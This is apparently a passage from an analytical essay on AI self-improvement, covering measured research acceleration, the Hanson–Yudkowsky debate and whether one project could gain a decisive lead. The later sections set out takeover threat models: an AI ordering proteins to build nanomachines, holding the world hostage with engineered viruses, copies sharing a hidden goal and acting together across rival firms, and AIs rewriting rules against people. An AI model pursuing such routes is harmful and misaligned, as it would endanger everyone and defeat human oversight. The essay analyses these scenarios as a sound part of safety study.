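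Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

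Another reason to suspect that 1.9 is too high is that it implies very large gains in efficiency. Ability depends on both training computing power and efficiency, so if the growth of computing power did not speed up, efficiency must account for the whole acceleration. If training computing power had been growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. That is three times the highest estimate in the table. Growth of eight- or ninefold would be enough for the index to rise 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic may have made the larger gains, since outsiders can't see its methods, but they would be remarkable, and 1.4 is easier to explain.

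A separate benchmark also suggests less acceleration. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Mythos Preview's high score on Anthropic's index to predict the length of the tasks it could complete 80% of the time. Todd expected about six hours, which would have been six months of progress in two months, and called the result a key thing to watch. According to Naam, METR's estimate was three hours.

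Staff said that AI mostly sped up people's work, with some signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. METR did not find that AI was running the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

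Taken literally, that doubling would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If labour has a weight of only one third, the gap would have to be under 1.5 points. But the answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR called them very weak evidence. If employees say they each get twelve times as much done while their company's progress only doubles, either they are overestimating their output or something else is holding them up, such as a shortage of chips or waiting for colleagues.

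#### What the public cannot check

Anthropic was allowed to remove private information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a description of what sped up Anthropic's research would help its rivals speed up theirs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the findings and accepted that the cuts make them harder to check. The removed material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several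 times during the work and isn't confident about this.

Anthropic's August risk report was more cautious in its public version than in its private one, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

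### How much AI does unaided

A loop that needs a person at every step can't run faster than the people in it, so it matters how much research AI can finish alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

Doubling an agent's success rate can save a researcher far more than twice as much time. Suppose a task would take the researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, using the agent saves an average of 11 minutes. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes. A steady rise in success rates could therefore produce a sudden rise in research speed, at least until checking takes up most of the researcher's time.

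But an unsupervised researcher would need to succeed far more than 46% of the time. An agent with that success rate would complete three tasks in a row only about 10% of the time, unless it could notice and repair its own failures. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The comparison with March is also inexact, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may have started giving the agents harder ones.

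Naam uses OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Up to July, the agents reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points double the length of task a model can manage, which implies about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, but a sixteenfold gap is too large to ignore. The gap also affects the calculation by Cunningham's team, because an ECI point earned on tidy benchmark tasks may add less to messy research than it seems to.

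Anthropic's records show AI getting better at research judgement, but the most quoted result covers only moments when a human researcher had chosen badly. The company took 129 such moments from real work sessions and asked its models what to do next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

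In another Anthropic test, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where it would have to work to add much to the loop.

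### Why counting code misleads

The most widely repeated figure for AI's role in its own development is Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges, which is over 80%. The company's leaders have put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Neither number measures acceleration. Compilers have written almost all of the world's machine code for decades, but we can't tell from that share how fast software is improving this year. A share also can't rise above 100%, so it must level off even if research keeps accelerating.

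The amount of code has no such ceiling, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

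Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code rose, and it now has Claude check every change first. Its staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. The formula for partial automation predicts bottlenecks like these.

### A faster pace or a runaway

METR's report alarmed many people who follow AI. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. That extrapolation may be right, but a doubled pace is not evidence that the loop sustains itself.

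In the three-factor model, a loop whose product is G, with G below 1, eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

1 / (1 − G)

provided that staff and chips keep growing at their old rate. This is also the formula for the total number of neutrons in a pile that has not gone critical. A rise in G from zero to 0.5 doubles the pace, and progress then continues at the new speed without accelerating further. Even the threefold pace at the top of METR's range requires a G of only 0.67. A loop above 1 would pass through a doubling as well, on its way to something much faster, so a single measurement of the pace can't distinguish them.

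The pace can also keep rising when the loop is not self-sustaining. If automation gradually raises G from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.8, the pace goes from two to three to five times the original. The loop would still depend on outside growth, and progress would slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it did not find that Anthropic would have accelerated on a fixed stock of chips, as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

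Some accelerations don't involve the loop. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress on three of its four measures of AI ability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped once when these models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as before. A new method can speed up progress in this way even if people do all the research. METR thought that causes other than AI also played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

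These are the figures that would best separate a limited speed-up from self-sustaining acceleration:

| Figure | Limited speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity from one model to the next, per ECI point | Stays below about 15% | Rises above about 15% and stays there |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, compared with growth in staff and chips | Slows when staff and chips stop growing | Keeps speeding up on fixed staff and chips |
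| Share of the research budget spent on running AI | Levels off well below half | Passes half and keeps rising |
| Share of important technical advances that AI makes without help | Stalls as the remaining work proves harder | Approaches the whole |
| Pace of progress in the year after a doubling | Stays near double | Rises again without extra inputs |

The 15% and the half come from one uncertain calibration, and better data would change them. Companies could collect most of this data cheaply. Cunningham's team suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The most useful figure is the productivity gain from each new model, because a company could learn it before release by giving the model to some of its teams and comparing them with the rest. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic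 would publish an analysis of how fast it is progressing. If it includes only the total speed-up since 2024, outsiders still won't know whether the loop's strength is approaching 1.

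## Whether one system or many would drive it

A self-sustaining loop of improvement can be spread across many companies. The world economy has built on its own inventions for centuries, and those inventions come from millions of firms. The fifth step of the takeoff claim is that AI would break this pattern, with one project improving so fast, and so much through its own work, that it would leave every other developer behind. Most people who object to Yudkowsky's scenario doubt that takeoff would be fast, but Hanson, in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, mainly doubted that it would be local, meaning confined to one project.

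### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions on improving them, keep the main improvements to itself, and stay closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

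The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was right about where computing was going and used its own tools to build better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because a good tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

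Yudkowsky replied that a mouse speeds up only a small part of an inventor's work and leaves the inventor's brain as it was. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he wrote, the story might have gone differently. He also pointed out that a small team gains little from improving itself. If its tools make it 50% more productive but the outside world supplies 99% of the technology it uses, the improvement applies to only 1% of its progress and speeds up the whole by 0.5%. An AI that could do all the work itself would get the full 50%, and the next improvement would build on that.

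Yudkowsky thinks a mind rewriting itself differs in kind from a firm improving its tools. That distinction explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also implies that one project can get far ahead of its rivals only if most of its progress comes from its own work. Today's AI companies don't yet meet that condition. AI does a growing share of their research, but they buy chips from suppliers that also serve their rivals, hire from the same pool of people and learn from the same published work.

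### Whether AIs can share what they learn

According to Hanson, the gap between competitors grows when a few design choices are crucial or when past wins in a market help a firm win again. It shrinks when information leaks, standards are shared or rivals trade with each other. He noted that one early form of life seems to have wiped out every other, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

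Yudkowsky expected very little knowledge to leak between AI projects, because AIs of different designs would form concepts in different internal languages. If two such AIs each saw an apple for the first time, neither could use the other's concept of it. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. Each project would therefore have to do its own learning, and any gains would stay with it.

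Hanson answered that visionaries always start out with incompatible designs, and commercial developers later settle on standards. He distinguished a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many small things it has learned). If AI improves mostly by adding content, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. To pull ahead, a project would need a long run of powerful insights about architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that gain was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

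Events since then have favoured Hanson's view on sharing. The leading language models have broadly similar architectures, learn from much of the same human text, and can pass work to one another in plain English. Developers also train cheaper models on the output of better ones. Hanson was also right that AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. But he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. The method that worked is much closer to that approach than to Cyc, the database of hand-entered common sense that he admired.

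Yudkowsky was right that an AI that could match people at one demanding job could also learn many others. He thought it unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would push AI smoothly up to ordinary human ability, and said in advance that this would "count as a hit against me to some degree". AI has since roughly followed that path. His main claim is still open because it is about what happens once AI does the research itself.

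### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a leading company's AI follows the growth equation from earlier, starting at A = 1 with k = 1.1 a year, and a rival's AI follows the same curve three months later. The table gives the leader's ability divided by the rival's.

| Time elapsed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| 2 years | 1.21 | 1.32 | 1.60 |
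| 3 years | 1.18 | 1.32 | 2.12 |
| 4 years | 1.16 | 1.32 | 6.60 |

With r = 1, the leader stays about 1.3 times ahead. With r = 1.2, the lead grows to 1.4 times after one year, 2.1 times after three and 6.6 times after four. With r = 0.8, it shrinks. So someone who doubts that returns are strong enough for a runaway should also doubt that one system's small head start would grow.

In every column, the rival reaches the leader's present level three months later. When r is above 1, the gap between their levels grows only because each three months brings more progress than the last.

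People who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world often overlook that a lead can grow in absolute terms while shrinking in relative terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their argument that once AI alone determines the pace of AI research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. With r = 0.8, the difference between the two ability scores does grow, from 0.6 after one year to 3.2 after four. But over the same period the leader goes from 26% better to 16% better, and few people would call that lead insurmountable.

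Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap with a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap can widen somewhat even if r isn't above 1. If AI doubled the pace of research at both companies and r stayed at 1, a three-month lead would grow from a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 and then stop growing.

How much a three-month lead matters also depends on how fast the work goes. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, the rival is one generation behind. Yudkowsky imagined human minds running on computers at ten thousand times normal speed. At that speed, a fifty-minute head start would amount to nearly a year of thought.

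#### Copying, theft and chips

The table assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that copying by itself would cut a 1.3-fold lead to 1.1 in a year. When r is above 1, growth widens a small lead at a rate of

(r − 1) × the leader's growth rate

With r = 1.2, this rate starts at 0.22 a year, while copying closes the lead at 1 a year. The lead therefore shrinks to about 4% over the first three and a half years, and starts to grow again only once the leader's ability is doubling every seven weeks. After 4.4 years, the leader is only about 10% ahead, compared with about 150 times ahead if its rival could not copy. Moderate copying is thus enough to keep competitors close together until very late in a runaway.

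The copying rate might change. It would fall if laboratories stopped publishing and selling access to their best models, and it might rise if AI became good at working out how rivals' products were made.

Copying alone doesn't let a rival overtake the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. With his illustrative inputs, learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stopped, the follower would still need twelve months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months, since it could do more research of its own.

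Theft closes the gap faster than imitation. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the leader's ability that same day. But the thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't get the staff or unpublished experiments that would help build the next one.

Unequal computing power favours the leader. Suppose two companies start level, but one has 27% fewer chips. If λ, the return to extra research effort, is 0.7, that company's k is 20% lower and it takes 25% longer to reach every level of ability. It is three months behind when the leader finishes its first year and a year behind when the leader finishes its fourth. By then, if r = 1.2, the leader is about 90 times as able as the other company. If its only advantage had been a three-month head start, it would be 6.6 times as able. Even if r = 0.8, the leader with more chips is 1.6 times as able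 after four years, and its lead is growing.

This matters most between countries. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Companies that buy from the same chip-makers tend to all get access to a better chip, even if the leader's AI helped design it. A supplier could change that by agreeing to sell only to the leader.

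### An industry that runs away together

Copying can keep rivals close, and Burtsev (2026) shows in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that improvements passing between laboratories can also make AI research self-amplifying as a whole, even when no laboratory is self-amplifying by itself.

Suppose there are two companies. A 1% improvement at either one leads to a further improvement of 0.7% there and 0.4% at the other. If the companies shared nothing, each further improvement would be smaller than the last, and the total would be about 3.3%. Because they do share, each round of improvement is 1.1 times as large as the one before, and after ten rounds it is 2.6 times as large as the original. For any number of companies, Burtsev puts these figures in a matrix, with a row for each company. In the simplest case, without delays, small improvements grow if the matrix's largest eigenvalue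 is above 1, and here it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

In this example, the runaway happens across the industry as a whole. A company that cut itself off to protect its lead would go back to 0.7 and stall, much as Engelbart's team would have done if it had tried to carry out UberTool's plan. Finding a weak loop inside one company therefore can't rule out a runaway across several. The figures of 0.7 and 0.4 are invented, and nobody has measured how much an improvement at one AI company helps the others.

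### The position in late 2026

No company has a clear lead among publicly released models. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October. Three weeks later, models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked ahead of Google's newest release (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

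The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading models. A company or government with enough chips can start from them even if the leaders share nothing, so they set a minimum level for every competitor. On 1 December, Amazon released an open-weight model that passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026).

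Public rankings may miss the models that matter most. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Their work on 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, suggests that neither company was many months ahead, at least on that kind of mathematics. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), one of the company's internal models found the core of an unexpectedly fast method on 16 October. OpenAI published its own solution ten days later.

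Together, this evidence favours many systems over one. But keeping the best models internal also stops rivals from studying them or training their own models on the answers, which cuts off an important route for copying. If AI takes over more of the research while laboratories share less of it, the loop will strengthen as copying weakens, and by the calculation above, a small lead could then start to grow.

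### What counts as one system

In 2026, AI systems do research in large groups. About 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and a company can start or stop thousands of copies of a model in minutes. "The first superhuman system" could therefore refer to one set of weights, one owner or one set of aims, and having one of these in common doesn't imply having the others. When a company sells access to its best model, copies of it may do research for several rival AI developers at the same time, so the gains from one model go to competing companies.

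Ownership matters most in determining who would drive a runaway takeoff, because the owner decides which chips and training runs each improvement goes into. The systems' aims matter more for what happens afterwards. If all the copies of a system had the same hidden goal, they might act together even while working for rival companies, and having many companies would then offer little protection.

Yudkowsky expected one large mind to outperform a crowd. He wrote that four chimpanzees don't add up to a human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other aren't equal to one who has read everything they have. A crowd of AI copies is an intermediate case. Its members still have to exchange most of their findings in words, but they all start with the same knowledge, and a better model can replace every one of them overnight. If progress comes mainly from crowds, the company with the most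 chips has the advantage, because it can run the most AI researchers. A smaller company could take the lead if progress comes instead from a single new design that thinks much better.

### From a lead in ability to power in the world

A company could be 6.6 times ahead on some scale of ability and still lack what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to give one party military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably gain one, as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* explains, because takeoff would be too fast for any institution or rival technology to stop it. He argued that the AI would then be so far ahead in technology and resources that nobody could displace it.

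*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, a common analogy. It also describes a weaker outcome, in which the state could subdue its adversaries in other ways but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A rival with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines doesn't need equal AI to deter an attack. To gain complete control, the leader would have to neutralise those missiles, which is much harder than staying ahead in AI research.

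*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that an AI would also need new technology to dominate the world, and that inventing technology takes experiments. Tests on chemicals, machines or living things take as long as the physical processes involved, and the essay argues that computers can't simulate most of these tests well enough to replace them. The AI would then need factories, power supplies, raw materials and permits. It couldn't simply defy governments until it had substantial military power, and it would need the same factories to get that power.

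Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would find a shorter route. It could email designs for proteins to a laboratory that makes and ships them within 72 hours, then use the proteins to build tiny machines that build better ones. A commenter on the essay suggested that such machines might double in number every 100 seconds and so produce a million nuclear missiles within hours, using uranium from the sea. Another replied that seawater contains very little uranium. The figures in that reply imply that one bomb would need the uranium from about two cubic kilometres of water and a million bombs would need the uranium from half the Mediterranean, so the supply of raw material would limit production however fast the machines doubled.

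The first commenter accepted the point about uranium but said that an AI could hold the world hostage with engineered viruses instead. This argument is more serious because threatening people requires much less industry than governing them. It weakens the objection that an AI would need factories, but not the objection that it would need experiments, since it would still have to be confident that an untested weapon would work.

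The dispute is mostly about how long the lead is compared with the plan's slowest unavoidable step. If that step is a 72-hour protein order, a three-month lead allows about thirty attempts in a row. If it is building a chip factory, the rival will have caught up with the leader's present ability long before the factory opens. Nobody knows whether a plan made entirely of fast steps exists. A decisive advantage within months is therefore possible, but a lead in AI research is weak evidence for it.

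Other governments would also react. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a state that fears permanent subjection would consider sabotage or attacks on data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that at most one party could win a race for such an advantage and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States. Hanson thought that most people would treat a serious plan to take over the world with AI as an act of war. He said that if takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

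A takeoff driven by many AIs would not necessarily be safer for people. Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs traded every improvement among themselves, humans couldn't install any of them in their own brains. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace with one another, and would be reluctant to endanger those institutions by seizing what humans own. That may be true, but the AIs could agree to change the rules so that they no longer protected people.

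### Signs to watch for

The number of months by which the second developer trails the first is more informative than the gap in their scores, which can widen while the lag stays the same. If the lag grows from one generation to the next, the leader must have more computing power or methods that others can't reproduce. METR's finding that progress sped up more at Anthropic than across all developers could be an early sign of this, though METR suggested more ordinary explanations.

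A single driver would also look more likely if one company's share of the world's AI chips kept rising, if it reserved its best models for its own research for longer and longer, or if a year passed without anyone matching its main results. The clearest sign would be a company whose progress no longer slowed when it lost access to outside research, a condition Engelbart's team could never meet.

The case for many systems driving a takeoff, rather than one, would be stronger if rivals kept reproducing major results within weeks, if open-weight models stayed only a few months behind, and if the lead kept passing from one developer to another. Outsiders can already track all three for public models. For internal models, they would need companies to tell an auditor when each model reached a given score, which would show the real lag between companies without revealing how they built their models.
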